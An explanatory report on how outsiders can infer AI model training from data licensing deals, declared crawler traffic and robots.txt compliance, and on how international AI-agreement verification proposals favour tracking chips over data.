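# Data licensing deals, web crawler traffic and human-data contracts as signals of AI model training

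## What training data is for, and what outsiders can see of its acquisition

AI developers train their models mostly on text, along with images, audio, video and computer code. They copy pages from the public web with programs called crawlers, and they buy licences to the archives of publishers and online platforms. They also pay people, from casual workers to physicians and mathematicians, to write and grade examples, and use existing models to write material for new ones. Developers rarely publish the details. But crawling, licensing and hiring all involve outsiders, who keep server logs, sign contracts and file accounts, and analysts use these records as indirect evidence that a developer is training a model. The strength of this evidence depends on what each kind of data is for and how long a developer can keep it before using it.

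### From raw data to a released model

A hypothetical developer releases a chat model one autumn. Its oldest training material is web text that its own crawler collected over several years, supplemented with public collections such as Common Crawl. Licensed newspapers, books and forum threads go into the same dataset. Engineers remove menus and duplicates, then discard much of the rest as low quality. They split what remains into tokens, the units a model processes, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

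Pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, draws on this store. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the errors slightly. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, noted that frontier development tends to take multiple months and that by early 2025 it was nearing a scale of hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The mix of data can change during the run. Many developers save their best material, such as textbooks or clean code, for the final part, so data licensed after the run began can still be used there.

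A pre-trained model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Developers shape its behaviour and skills in later stages called post-training, which use most of the human data, meaning material that paid people write, grade or demonstrate. Some of these people write sample answers for the model to imitate. Others compare pairs of its answers, and developers use their judgements to train it towards the preferred kind. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and a grader scores each attempt. Developers call a task packaged with its setting and grader an RL environment. After testing and release, the product may fetch current web pages to answer users' questions. The right to fetch them, called live access, has its own contracts, and the fetching creates its own crawler traffic, but neither involves training.

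Developers can use synthetic data, which is written wholly or partly by a model, at either stage. They may have a model rewrite web pages for pre-training, or they may train a new model on an older one's answers, which is called distillation. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts as it produces them.

These materials stay useful for very different lengths of time. A 2020 web page on Roman history is about as useful for training a model in 2026 as it was in 2021. Coverage of recent events becomes outdated, and *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) lists other ways a dataset can lose value, including deliberate poisoning and the leakage of test questions into it. Licensed text itself lasts as long as other text, but the contract may end sooner. Most large licences give access for a limited time, and some deliver a continuous feed instead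 of an archive.

Human data varies most in how long it stays useful. A physician's worked answer stays useful for years, while a ranking of two answers from a particular model loses value once the developer replaces that model, because the successor makes different mistakes. Developers therefore tend to collect such rankings close to the training that uses them. They can reuse an RL environment on successive models until the models solve it every time. They can generate synthetic data in the week they need it, so they don't have to store it in advance.

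### Who can observe what

Different outsiders hold different pieces of this.

| Observer | What it can see | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Website owner | Which pages a crawler requested and when, and its user agent (the name the program gives for itself) | Requests to other sites; what happens to the copy |
| Content delivery network (a company that serves many sites' pages from its own machines) | Requests across all its customers, and so trends over time | Sites outside its network; what happens to the copy |
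| Licensor | Price, term, permitted uses and delivery date in its own contract | Whether and when the buyer trains on the material |
| Data vendor | Type of task, number of items, deadline, sometimes answers from an unreleased model | The customer's other suppliers and its computing |
| Investor reading filings | Data revenue at listed companies, some contract lengths | Private companies; often the customer's name; the most recent months |
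| Journalist | Announcements, court documents, accounts from staff and contract workers | Deals that nobody talks about |
| Government | Any of the above where the law lets it demand records, plus customs data and intelligence | Whatever it lacks the power, or a reason, to ask for |

Nobody in the table, except perhaps a government, observes the training itself. The licensor is close to one end of the process and the data vendor to the other, but confidentiality clauses usually prevent both from discussing it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mapped the flows between providers and buyers in 78 deals, using public announcements, company filings and media reports because most transactions remain private. They call their map incomplete but representative. It is hard to check whether it is representative, because both sides kept the missing deals private.

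Brokers further limit what outsiders can see. Buyers need to examine a dataset to judge it, but anyone who examines it can copy it, so sellers hesitate to show their data and brokers act as intermediaries. A publisher that sells through a broker may not know which developer ends up with its text.

### When an observation is a signal

A signal is an observation that is more likely if a given kind of training is under way than if it is not. The likelihood ratio measures its strength:

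likelihood ratio = P(observation, if training is under way) ÷ P(observation, if it is not)

The odds of training after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose an analyst sees a 20% chance that a mid-sized software company is pre-training a large model of its own. That is odds of 1 to 4. The company's crawler then triples its requests. The analyst guesses that 60% of companies in the middle of such a project would show a jump like this, and that 30% of the others would too, perhaps because they are building a search product. The ratio is 2, the odds become 2 to 4, and the probability rises from 20% to 33%. (All these numbers are invented.)

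The ratios for two signals can be multiplied together only when the signals have no common cause apart from training, and data deals and crawler traffic often do have one. Suppose the company now signs a licence with a news publisher. If 40% of companies that train models would do so and 20% of those that do not, the ratio is again 2, and multiplying by it would give a probability of 50%. But a search product would explain the licence as well as the crawling. Among companies that do not train models but whose crawling has jumped, the share with a news licence might be 35%. The second ratio is then 40 ÷ 35, or about 1.1, and the probability rises only to 36%.

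The ratio also depends on the question. Whether a developer is training at all is, for the largest companies, barely a question: they train something nearly all the time, their crawlers run continuously, and another month of crawling has a ratio close to 1. It is a real question for a company with no known model, or for a government programme. There an order for thousands of expert-written problems with graders would tell an analyst a good deal, since few buyers have another use for them. (Testing models that someone else built is one.)

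Estimating the size of a training run requires a different comparison, between a large run and a small one. The amount of computation depends partly on the amount of data, but outsiders see at best what a developer acquires. They don't see how much of it survives filtering or how many times the developer trains on it. Contract prices help little, because the value of a dataset depends on what data the buyer already has.

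When a training run takes place is the hardest of the three questions to answer from crawled and licensed text, because developers can store that text for years. Human grading of a current model's answers is better evidence of timing, because it becomes less useful as the model changes.

### Why chips are easier to track than data

Data is almost perfectly what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. A single licensed archive can be used in many training runs at once, at different sites. Most licences are also non-exclusive, so the licensor can sell the same archive to a competitor. By contrast, while one developer is using a chip's computing power, nobody else can use it.

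*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares computing power, or compute, with data on four properties. Compute scores high on all four because outsiders can detect it, its owner can exclude others from it, anyone can count it, and few companies supply it. Data scores low on detectability and concentration of supply, and medium on the other two. Once a file is public, people can easily copy and reshare it, even if the original host deletes it. Researchers call this the copy problem.

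Training text needs far less physical infrastructure than the chips used to train on it. Ten trillion tokens of English text, at around four bytes each, take up about 40 terabytes. Baker and colleagues price a two-terabyte drive at $90, so the text would fit on twenty drives costing $1,800, which a developer could keep in a cupboard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, which takes a power plant to supply.

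The number of data purchases therefore doesn't show how many training runs took place, because one purchase can serve many runs and a run can go ahead without any purchase. The number of chips a company owns limits how much training it can do with them in a month, but the amount of data it holds sets no such limit.

Chips are not transparent either, since finding a data centre does not reveal which models are inside it. Data is also less freely available than the word "nonrival" suggests. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that it has become effectively excludable as websites restrict crawling and AI use, while ageing and contamination make old collections less useful. Developers therefore keep acquiring more data, which is why there are traces for outsiders to look for.

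### What the literature on verifying AI agreements tracks

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods that states could use to detect unauthorised data centres and training runs in other countries. Five need little or no consent from the suspected country: satellite and thermal imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two rely on chips that report their location or their use.

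Energy and hardware provide most of the evidence. A verifier that can measure the energy reaching a data centre can estimate the computation done there, though Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. A surge in chip imports beyond what a country's declared facilities need is also a warning sign. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones and a hidden data centre is hard to find later.

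The financial monitoring in these proposals also focuses on hardware. Wasil and colleagues would have banks flag unusual purchases of AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart add raw materials and data-centre components. A large payment for data could in principle appear in the same records, but neither paper lists it as something to look for.

The papers treat personnel as a source of evidence because large groups struggle to keep secrets. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Their list of people who might know of a violation includes researchers, officials, construction crews, chip suppliers and procurement staff. It omits the contract workers who write and grade training data, many of whom work outside the company. The papers discuss open sources, such as news reports and social media posts, mainly as a way to spot hidden construction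 or the effects of a model already in use.

Data acquisition does not appear among Wasil and colleagues' ten methods, in Scher and Thiergart's list of national intelligence operations, or among the six layers of verification and the supplementary mechanisms that Baker and colleagues describe. All three papers instead discuss training data as something to restrict or check. An agreement might restrict which data developers use, and a developer might have to declare its data so that a verifier can rerun part of the training and compare results. Such checks need the developer's cooperation, and they concern data already used in a run.

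Baker and colleagues give a reason for basing verification on compute rather than data. They rate data as only somewhat specialised, because smaller projects use similar text collections and human feedback. They also rate its physical footprint as small. A verifier that tried to account for all the data would have to pry into a lot of unrelated activity.

Scher and Thiergart assume the opponent is a state willing to spend billions of dollars on deception. Such a state could train on text it already holds without signing any licences, so the omission looks sound in that case. A commercial developer that announces its partnerships and buys from listed companies is much easier to monitor, but the verification papers were not written with that kind of developer in mind.

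Baker and colleagues still see a use for detection methods that a determined violator can get around, because evasion may expose the violator elsewhere. For example, hiding a data centre under water might require help from one of the few companies that know how to build one. The same reasoning would apply to data acquisition, because a developer that crawls through intermediaries or buys through a broker increases the number of people who could reveal it.

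## Licensing agreements with publishers and platforms

A licensing agreement gives an AI developer the right to use a publisher's or platform's content for training, live access, or both. These agreements are the easiest sign of data acquisition to find because companies announce many of them, sometimes with the price. But the parties usually keep secret the terms that would show whether the developer intends to train on the content, which makes the agreements hard to interpret.

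### What an agreement contains

A publisher can deliver its content as an archive, which is a copy of what it has published up to a certain date, or as a feed that carries new items as they appear. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, has sold both. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) recounts that the AP agreed in 2023 to license its archive to OpenAI, and that Google said in January 2025 that the AP would supply a real-time feed for the Gemini assistant. Reddit, a discussion site with a vast number of short posts, sells access to an API, an interface that lets the buyer's software request posts automatically.

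A deal that delivers decades of old articles suggests that the buyer plans to train on them, since a company that only wants to answer questions about today's news has little use for an archive. Feeds and interfaces are more ambiguous, because the buyer can store the data and, if the contract allows, train on it later. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list Google's access to Reddit as serving both search and training.

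The contract then sets out what the buyer may do. Training rights let the buyer copy the content into a dataset. If the contract allows live access, display rights limit how much of the content an answer may show. The New York Times sold Amazon both kinds of rights in May 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the multiyear agreement includes summaries and short excerpts of Times articles in Amazon's products, and according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025), Amazon may also train its large language models on the content. When HarperCollins licensed non-fiction books to Microsoft for training, the terms also restricted how much text a model could reproduce word for word.

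Most known contracts run for two to five years. A developer that only wanted to train one model on an archive could take a single delivery, because the end of the licence does not undo the training. A multi-year term therefore suggests that the buyer wants new material, either for live answers or for later models.

Exclusive agreements are rare, and the best-known example is doubtful. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, as exclusive and use it to illustrate the higher prices that exclusive rights command. But in 2026 News Corp licensed the *Journal* and other titles to Meta for both training and live answers, so OpenAI's rights were either narrower than "exclusive" suggests or not exclusive at all.

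Large buyers mostly pay a fixed fee for a period. People Inc., a magazine publisher, has described its agreement with Meta as an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal", according to Digiday's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. Other contracts add a variable payment or charge by the item. HarperCollins received $5,000 per book and gave half to the author, and the image library Freepik charged two to four cents per picture. A seller can infer something about the developer's activity from a fee that rises with use, but learns nothing from a flat fee after the contract is signed.

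Some of the payment may not be money. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp combines cash with credits for OpenAI's services. OpenAI's three-year agreement with the news site Axios includes funding to open four local newsrooms, according to Digiday's list of 2025 publisher deals. Credits tie the publisher to the developer's products. They also cost the developer less than their face value, so a headline total that includes them overstates what the developer paid for the content.

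### How agreements become public

Licensing deals most often become public through press releases, in which both sides choose what to reveal. In October 2026 the broadcaster CNN announced a multiyear agreement covering AI products at Google. TheWrap's *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google* noted that CNN did not give the price, name the products or say whether Google may train on CNN's journalism.

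Publishers have a legal reason to announce these agreements. When American courts decide whether unlicensed copying is fair use, they consider harm to the market for the work, and that harm is easier to show if there is a working market for licences. Danielle Coffey, head of the publishers' trade body News/Media Alliance, told Digiday that Meta's deals "reinforce the strength of the licensing market". A developer that relies on fair use therefore has an incentive to keep its licensing deals quiet or avoid them.

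Leaks often reveal terms that press releases omit. Condé Nast's agreement with Meta became known in November 2026 after Roger Lynch, Condé Nast's departing chief executive, mentioned it at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people and two people told Digiday. Contracts that involve the original authors are also hard to keep secret. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) includes Cambridge University Press in its list of deals based on a trade-press report that the publisher had written to 20,000 authors to ask for their consent.

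Company filings are the most reliable source, but they almost always come from the seller. A listed company has to tell investors about contracts that matter to its results, and a contract that matters to a publisher may be trivial to a developer the size of Google. Even the seller may not need to report the contract separately. For example, People Inc. told investors that Meta and Apple News contributed significantly to $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue in one quarter, but outsiders cannot work out Meta's share from that total.

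Lawsuits mostly show which developers have no licence from the plaintiff. In its complaint against Anthropic, Reddit argued that the company had scraped its site while competitors paid, according to Media and the Machine's *Reddit v. Anthropic*. The lawsuits and settlements over books also concern material that developers obtained without a contract. Some publishers sue one developer while licensing to another. Axios listed several, including The Atlantic and Condé Nast, which have agreements with OpenAI and are suing the developer Cohere.

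### Reddit and News Corp

Reddit said in its February 2024 prospectus, filed before it sold shares to the public, that it had signed data-licensing contracts that would pay it at least $203 million over the next two to three years, according to 404 Media's *Reddit we are in the early stages of monetizing our user base*. Reuters reported that Google's deal with Reddit was worth about $60 million a year.

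The two figures are compatible, but adding them together would count Google twice. Over two or three years, Google would pay $120 million to $180 million, which is 59% to 89% of the $203 million total and leaves $23 million to $83 million for all other customers. Jia and colleagues mistakenly write that Reddit had "banked" $203 million by early 2024, when this was the value of contracts that still had years to run.

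The filing is good evidence that Reddit had sold access to its posts and that buyers valued them, but it provides little evidence about any particular training run. Reddit's posts were on the open web for years before these contracts, so someone may have trained on them before the contracts were signed. The signing date is also of little use in predicting a model's release, and the annual payment doesn't show how many posts Google's software requested.

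All the amounts for News Corp's deals come from press reports. Its five-year agreement with OpenAI was worth more than $250 million, according to reports cited in Mediaweek's *Meta to pay News Corp up to US$50m a year*. Under its March 2026 agreement, Meta would pay up to $50 million a year for at least three years for content from the United States and the United Kingdom, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in Roush (2026), *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal*. The *Journal* cited people familiar with the matter and may have had good sources, since News Corp is its parent company. But News Corp confirmed only that the deal existed, according to Engadget's *Meta signs a multimillion dollar AI licensing deal with News Corp*.

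Both agreements average about $50 million a year, but one figure is a minimum and the other a maximum, so they don't show which company pays more. Together they would bring in roughly $25 million a quarter, or about 1% of the $2.28 billion in revenue that News Corp reported for the first quarter of its 2027 financial year. An amount that small could be included in a larger line of the accounts without being noticeable.

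The *Journal*'s report on Meta is unusually specific about the purpose of the deal. Meta may retrieve new articles for users of its AI products and may train on other content, such as story archives. If so, the yearly payments don't necessarily reflect yearly training, because they would be the same whether Meta used the archive for training once or for every new model.

### An academic publisher's accounts

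Wiley, an American publisher of journals and textbooks, reports its AI licensing revenue to shareholders. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put this revenue at $23 million, citing the company's 2025 proxy filing, and describe the licence as time-limited and restricted to a controlled environment. Jia and colleagues list $44 million for a 2024 agreement between Wiley and an unnamed large technology company. The figures may cover different periods or different numbers of contracts, and the $23 million figure is better documented.

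Accounts like these can help show when a buyer received material, which announcements cannot. Under American accounting rules, a publisher that licenses a finished archive generally records the fee once the buyer has the material and may use it, while it spreads the fee for continuing updates over the life of the contract. A large sum in one quarter followed by nothing therefore suggests a bulk delivery, which fits training better than live access does. The accounts cannot show whether the buyer trained on the material. Wiley's, for example, could show only that a buyer had received its journals by the end of a financial year.

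Informa, the owner of Taylor & Francis, is in the same position as Wiley. Jia and colleagues list two agreements it made in 2024, one with Microsoft for $10 million and another with an undisclosed buyer for $65 million. They class 15 of their 73 entries as academic, but two of those are agreements that the AI developer DeepMind made with Moorfields Hospital and the NHS in Britain. They mark the status of several others as unclear.

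### How many deals there are

Three groups have counted AI data deals. Their totals are close enough to look like confirmation of one another, but they measure different things.

| | Jia and colleagues | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas | Media and the Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 73 | 78 | 91 |
| Period | 2016 to 2025 | 2020 to 2025 | 2023 to June 2026 |
| Method | A list compiled from company pages, press reports and court cases | Public announcements, company filings and media reports | One person's spreadsheet of announced or reported deals |
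| Amounts | 57 give none | Terms for 24 deals, some without a price | Counts by year, buyer and type of content |

Jia and colleagues use the broadest definition of a deal. Their 73 entries include four disputes, among them the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI, and some cases whose status they mark as unclear. They also count Pinterest's use of its own users' pictures. OpenAI is the largest buyer with 24 entries, but two of those are disputes.

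The disclosed amounts add up to $677.3 million. This total counts one year of Google's payments to Reddit but all five years of OpenAI's payments to News Corp, which make up 37% of it. It is a poor estimate of what developers have spent, because 57 of the 73 entries have no disclosed amount.

The 24 transactions that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas detail include Meta's purchase of a 49% stake in Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and the takeover of Informatica by Salesforce, a software company. They also list free public datasets and a $1.5 billion court settlement between Anthropic and book authors. All of these involve data, but most are very different from a licence to train on a publisher's archive. The details also differ between lists. For Tempus, a health-data company, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give $200 million over three years, while Jia and colleagues give $72.8 million.

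The third and most recent count comes from Rob Kelly, a newsletter publisher. He has recorded deals since January 2023 and had reached 91 by June 2026, according to Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026). News publishers account for 48 of them, music and audio for 16, and images and video for 12. Kelly also found 24 public agreements for OpenAI, almost twice as many as for Microsoft or Meta.

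Any count of licensing deals depends on what its author treats as one deal. Google's paid AI news programme now covers more than 400 publications, according to CNA's *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google's AI news program*, and could be counted as one deal or more than 400. Jia and colleagues recorded a similar arrangement, between the AI company ProRata and over 500 publishers, as a single entry.

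Nobody knows how many agreements remain private. Kelly quotes JC Cangilla, who used to negotiate content deals for Meta, as saying that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. At that ratio, the 91 public deals would imply between 4,550 and 9,100 private ones, and the public record would cover about 1% to 2% of the total. This is one dealmaker's guess, with no published method, and many of the private contracts may be tiny. Even if the guess is ten times too high, most deals would still be private.

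### From training rights to live access

Kelly found that two of the 12 new deals in 2023 involved live access or attribution, as did 11 of 28 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, when the total dipped. The share of such deals therefore rose from about 17% to 39%, and then to at least two-thirds. Extrapolating from half a year, Kelly projects 34 out of 36 for 2026.

These numbers show that a new licence has become weaker evidence of training. In 2023, an analyst who read about an agreement between a publisher and an AI company could reasonably assume it covered training data. By 2025, such agreements more often supplied current articles to a chatbot. The numbers do not show that developers stopped wanting training rights, because a contract can include both live access and training, as Amazon's with the *New York Times* does.

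Commercial reasons explain much of the change. A chatbot that answers questions about an election or a product needs current text every day, whereas a developer has little reason to license an archive once it has a copy or has crawled much of the same material. Digiday concluded that these deals are now valuable to journalism businesses more for live use than for training. Press Gazette, which keeps a running list of deals and lawsuits, similarly notes that publishers commonly let AI companies use their articles as reference points for answers in exchange for use of the companies' technology.

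### What the absence of a deal shows

Anthropic is the clearest example of why a lack of public licences does not imply a lack of training. By June 2026 Anthropic, one of the largest developers, had trained several generations of its Claude models, which were among the most capable in the world, but Kelly had found no public licence from it.

Anthropic may well have had private licensing deals. Its *Model training notice* lists among its sources datasets it purchases and non-public datasets it obtains from businesses. Marty Pesis of Troveo, a company that supplies data to AI developers, told Kelly that he thinks Anthropic has paid for content privately. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas name Anthropic as one of Wiley's buyers. That conflicts with Kelly's statement that Anthropic had never disclosed a public deal, unless the arrangement with Wiley was not a content licence. Jia and colleagues list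 Amazon's cloud business and Perplexity among Wiley's customers, but not Anthropic.

Anthropic also had a legal reason not to buy content from news publishers. According to Ehsan, media executives said in August 2026 that the company considered its use of their content fair use and had no plans to license it.

A few months later, just before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Anthropic signed its first known paid licence with a news publisher, the AP. The trade magazine *Adweek* reported the deal, citing two unnamed people. Neither company has disclosed the price or the term. Ehsan describes the content as polling data for election night, while *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic 首次掏钱买新闻内容授权*, an account of the same report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, refers to live election results. In both accounts, Claude showed the data to users with a credit to the AP. Neither account mentions training,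 so the deal adds no evidence about how Anthropic trains its models.

The pattern extends beyond Anthropic. DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI all trained large models during the period Jia and colleagues cover, and none is a named buyer. In a country where publishers rarely sue or developers rarely announce contracts, the absence of a public licence is little evidence either way about whether a developer is training a model (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

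### What the presence of a deal shows

Public deals are only slightly better evidence of training. Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, has signed agreements with many publishers, but a search service may want articles to quote rather than to train on. Developers also buy licences to avoid lawsuits. Kelly thinks OpenAI spends heavily on licences partly for this reason and partly to win the goodwill of publishers whose cooperation it may need later. If OpenAI is trying to avoid lawsuits, a licence might cover text it has already trained on, and would then be better evidence of past training than of new training.

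The number of deals a developer signs is an even worse indicator of the scale of its training. The list compiled by Jia and colleagues has 24 entries for OpenAI and six for Google, but this does not mean that Google trains at a quarter of OpenAI's scale. Google runs the largest web search engine and owns YouTube, so it has less need to buy data.

A company may never use a right to train on licensed content, but a contract that explicitly grants this right is better evidence of training than one that mentions only links and summaries. The type of content also matters. A company might license news articles so that its chatbot can fetch them to answer questions, but it would have little reason to license 200 million stock pictures for that purpose. Freepik licensed roughly that many to AI companies for about $6 million. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe the pictures as material for pre-training,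 and it is hard to think of another use for so many. A similar purchase by a company with no known image model would be a strong signal that it was developing one.

### What buyers reveal about their plans

The content that a developer pays for shows what it wants its products to do. Pesis told Kelly that an AI company had bought a database of dog barks from him, which suggests that the company was working on recognising or generating sound. ElevenLabs, a company known for synthetic voices, licensed songs for training in 2025, a sign that it was moving into music. David Buttle, a publishing consultant, told Digiday he thinks Meta wants the many product recommendations and gift guides in Condé Nast's magazines for the shopping features of its assistant, Muse.

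Per-item prices can also give a rough idea of quantity. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, OpenAI and Meta paid around $5 million in total for unpublished footage from video creators, at $1 to $4 per minute. That is 1.25 million to 5 million minutes, or about 21,000 to 83,000 hours. Quantity can't be calculated this way from flat fees, and estimates for text also require converting articles or books into tokens.

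Agreements can also indicate a company's commercial plans in particular countries. Meta's deals include News Corp's British titles and Le Monde in France, and in November 2026 it launched Muse in the United Kingdom. Users in each new country ask about local news, sport and politics, which an assistant cannot answer well from American sources. These contracts are probably better evidence of where Meta planned to offer its assistant than of when it was training the underlying model.

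## Declared crawlers in server logs and network statistics

Licensing contracts usually bind both sides to secrecy, but website owners are free to publish what they know about the crawlers that visit them. A web server can record every request it receives in a file called a server log, so a developer that copies pages with its own crawler leaves a line there for each one. Here is an invented example:

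```
192.0.2.44 [14/Oct/2026:03:12:45 +0000] "GET /history/roman-roads.html" 200 48213 "GPTBot"
```

From left to right, the line gives the requesting computer's address, the date and time, and the page requested. The code 200 means that the server sent the page, whereas 403 would mean that it refused. The number 48213 is the size of the reply in bytes. The last item is the user agent, which in practice is a longer string containing the crawler's name. GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for training data. The site's owner therefore knows that a program calling itself GPTBot copied a page about Roman roads at 3:12 one morning, but not whether the page passed filtering or whether OpenAI trained on it.

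### Checking a crawler's name

The sender of a request sets the user agent, so any program can identify itself as GPTBot. Impostors have a reason to do this, because many sites allow well-known crawlers and block unknown ones.

The simplest way to check a declared crawler's identity is to compare the request's IP address with the ranges that the crawler's operator publishes. Cloudflare, a content delivery network, is the main public source of statistics on crawler traffic. Its *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) reported that most leading AI crawlers passed this check, but that Anthropic lagged in verification, which made its crawler easier to impersonate.

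A site owner can also look up which network an address belongs to. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) checked this in 40 days of logs from 36 Duke University websites and found that 99.76% of visits under the name GPTBot came from a single Microsoft network. When one network accounted for over 90% of a crawler's visits, the study treated visits from other networks as probable impostors.

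This rule flagged 18 crawlers, but mostly for a handful of visits each. GPTBot had about three suspicious visits out of 1,225 (0.24%). Googlebot, Google's main crawler, had 33 out of 9,103, from more than twenty networks. The university had already filtered out some impostors before they reached the logs, so less protected sites probably receive more. The rule can also flag genuine visits. It marked ClaudeBot visits from Google's cloud as suspicious because most ClaudeBot visits came from Amazon's, but Anthropic rents computers from both companies.

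Cryptographic signatures give the strongest proof of identity. Under a scheme called Web Bot Auth, a crawler's operator publishes a key on its own website and signs each request with a matching secret key. The server checks the signature against the published key, and an impostor cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key. In August 2025 Cloudflare said the leading AI crawlers had not yet adopted the scheme. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), a proposal for machine-readable terms of access, reports that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, took up the scheme as a draft standard on September 1, 2026.

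Chowdhury points out that a signed statement of purpose proves who made it, but not that it is true. A developer could sign a request that gives its purpose as "search" and still train on the page.

### Separate crawlers for separate purposes

OpenAI and Anthropic each use different names for different kinds of fetching:

| Purpose | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting training data | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
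| Building a search index | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot |
| Fetching a page for a user's question | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User |

Meta also uses one crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent, to collect training data and another, facebookexternalhit, to fetch pages that people link to on social media so that Meta can show a preview.

Googlebot collects pages for both Google's search engine and AI training, which makes it a mixed-purpose crawler. Microsoft's Bingbot is another. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear complain that publishers cannot tell why Google has fetched a page (*Content Independence Day, one year on*, Cloudflare report, July 2026). Publishers can refuse some AI uses by naming "Google-Extended" in their crawling rules, but that name appears only in the rules. Googlebot still fetches the page for search, and the log entry looks the same either way.

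*The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) reports that Googlebot made 4.5% of all requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in 2025, while all other AI crawlers together made 4.2%. But Google would crawl the web for its search engine even if it trained no models, so a visit from Googlebot is almost no evidence of training. A visit from GPTBot is better evidence that a developer is collecting training data, but it is not evidence that a training run is under way.

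### What robots.txt asks and which crawlers obey

Website owners use a file called robots.txt to state which crawlers may fetch which pages. The convention dates from 1994 and relies on crawlers to comply voluntarily, because the file itself does not block requests.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected these files from the million most visited websites. In September 2025, 10.6% of the sites barred GPTBot completely, 9.1% barred ClaudeBot, and 4.0% barred Googlebot. The share barring GPTBot was higher among the top thousand sites (25.2%) and news outlets (34.2%).

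Robots.txt files are public and sometimes reveal a licence. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers but disallowed others, a difference they attributed to licensing agreements. If a newspaper made the same exception for a developer with no announced deal, that would hint at a private one.

A crawler that obeys robots.txt may be missing from a site's log only because the site's owner disallowed it. Kim and colleagues tested whether crawlers obey by changing the robots.txt file on one busy university site every two weeks. The original version restricted almost nothing. Later versions specified a 30-second wait between pages, then allowed only one directory, and finally disallowed all pages. Eight crawlers, mostly from search engines, were exempt from the last two rules.

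The table gives the share of each crawler's requests that complied with each rule.

| Crawler | Wait 30 seconds | One directory only | No pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 40% | 0% | 3% |

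Across all crawler types, average compliance fell from 62% for the waiting time to 31% for the single directory and 26% for the full ban. Kim and colleagues concluded that crawlers are less likely to obey stricter rules. But GPTBot and ClaudeBot, the two training crawlers that matter most here, obeyed the full ban completely. Compliance with the waiting time is hard to interpret because many crawlers left 30 seconds between pages before the rule existed.

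If a site bars GPTBot and ClaudeBot, their absence from its log is not evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has stopped collecting data. Bytespider ignored the ban almost entirely, and ByteDance does not promise that it will respect robots.txt. These results come from one site in early 2025, and crawler operators can change their policies at any time.

### Pages fetched to answer a question

AI search agents fetch pages when a user asks a question, and a site owner could easily mistake this traffic for the collection of training data. Chen, Canini and colleagues (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026) studied this traffic by running two websites between September and November 2026. The pages contained unique, unguessable codes. The researchers asked AI services questions about these pages, then matched the answers to the requests in their server logs.

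OpenAI and Anthropic typically sent one request per question, under the names ChatGPT-User and Claude-User. Software from xAI, which makes the Grok models, typically sent six requests per question and identified itself as ordinary browsers, so its requests would be missed in a log sorted by declared crawlers.

These fetches are live access, not training, because the service only adds the page's text to the model's input for that answer. The codes in the experiment were new and the models could not have guessed them, so a correct answer showed that the service had read the page, which requires no training.

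The traffic also follows people's habits. Belson found that ChatGPT-User's requests had a weekly rhythm and dropped between June and August 2025, when many students and office workers were on holiday. Cloudflare's *A deeper look at AI crawlers* (2025) reports that training crawls are erratic and have no clear cycle. Analysts can use this difference as a rough check on declared purposes, and would have reason to doubt that a crawler serves users if it fetched just as many pages at night and during holidays.

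A page can still reach a training dataset indirectly if its site blocks only GPTBot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that a chatbot company may train on its users' conversations, which can contain text from pages that ChatGPT-User fetched.

The number of fetches does not show how often a service uses a page. It can understate use, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all kept copies and reused them to answer other customers, OpenAI for about half an hour and the other two for a day or more. It can also overstate use, because xAI sent between 4 and 14 requests for a single page when the server refused the request or could not find the page.

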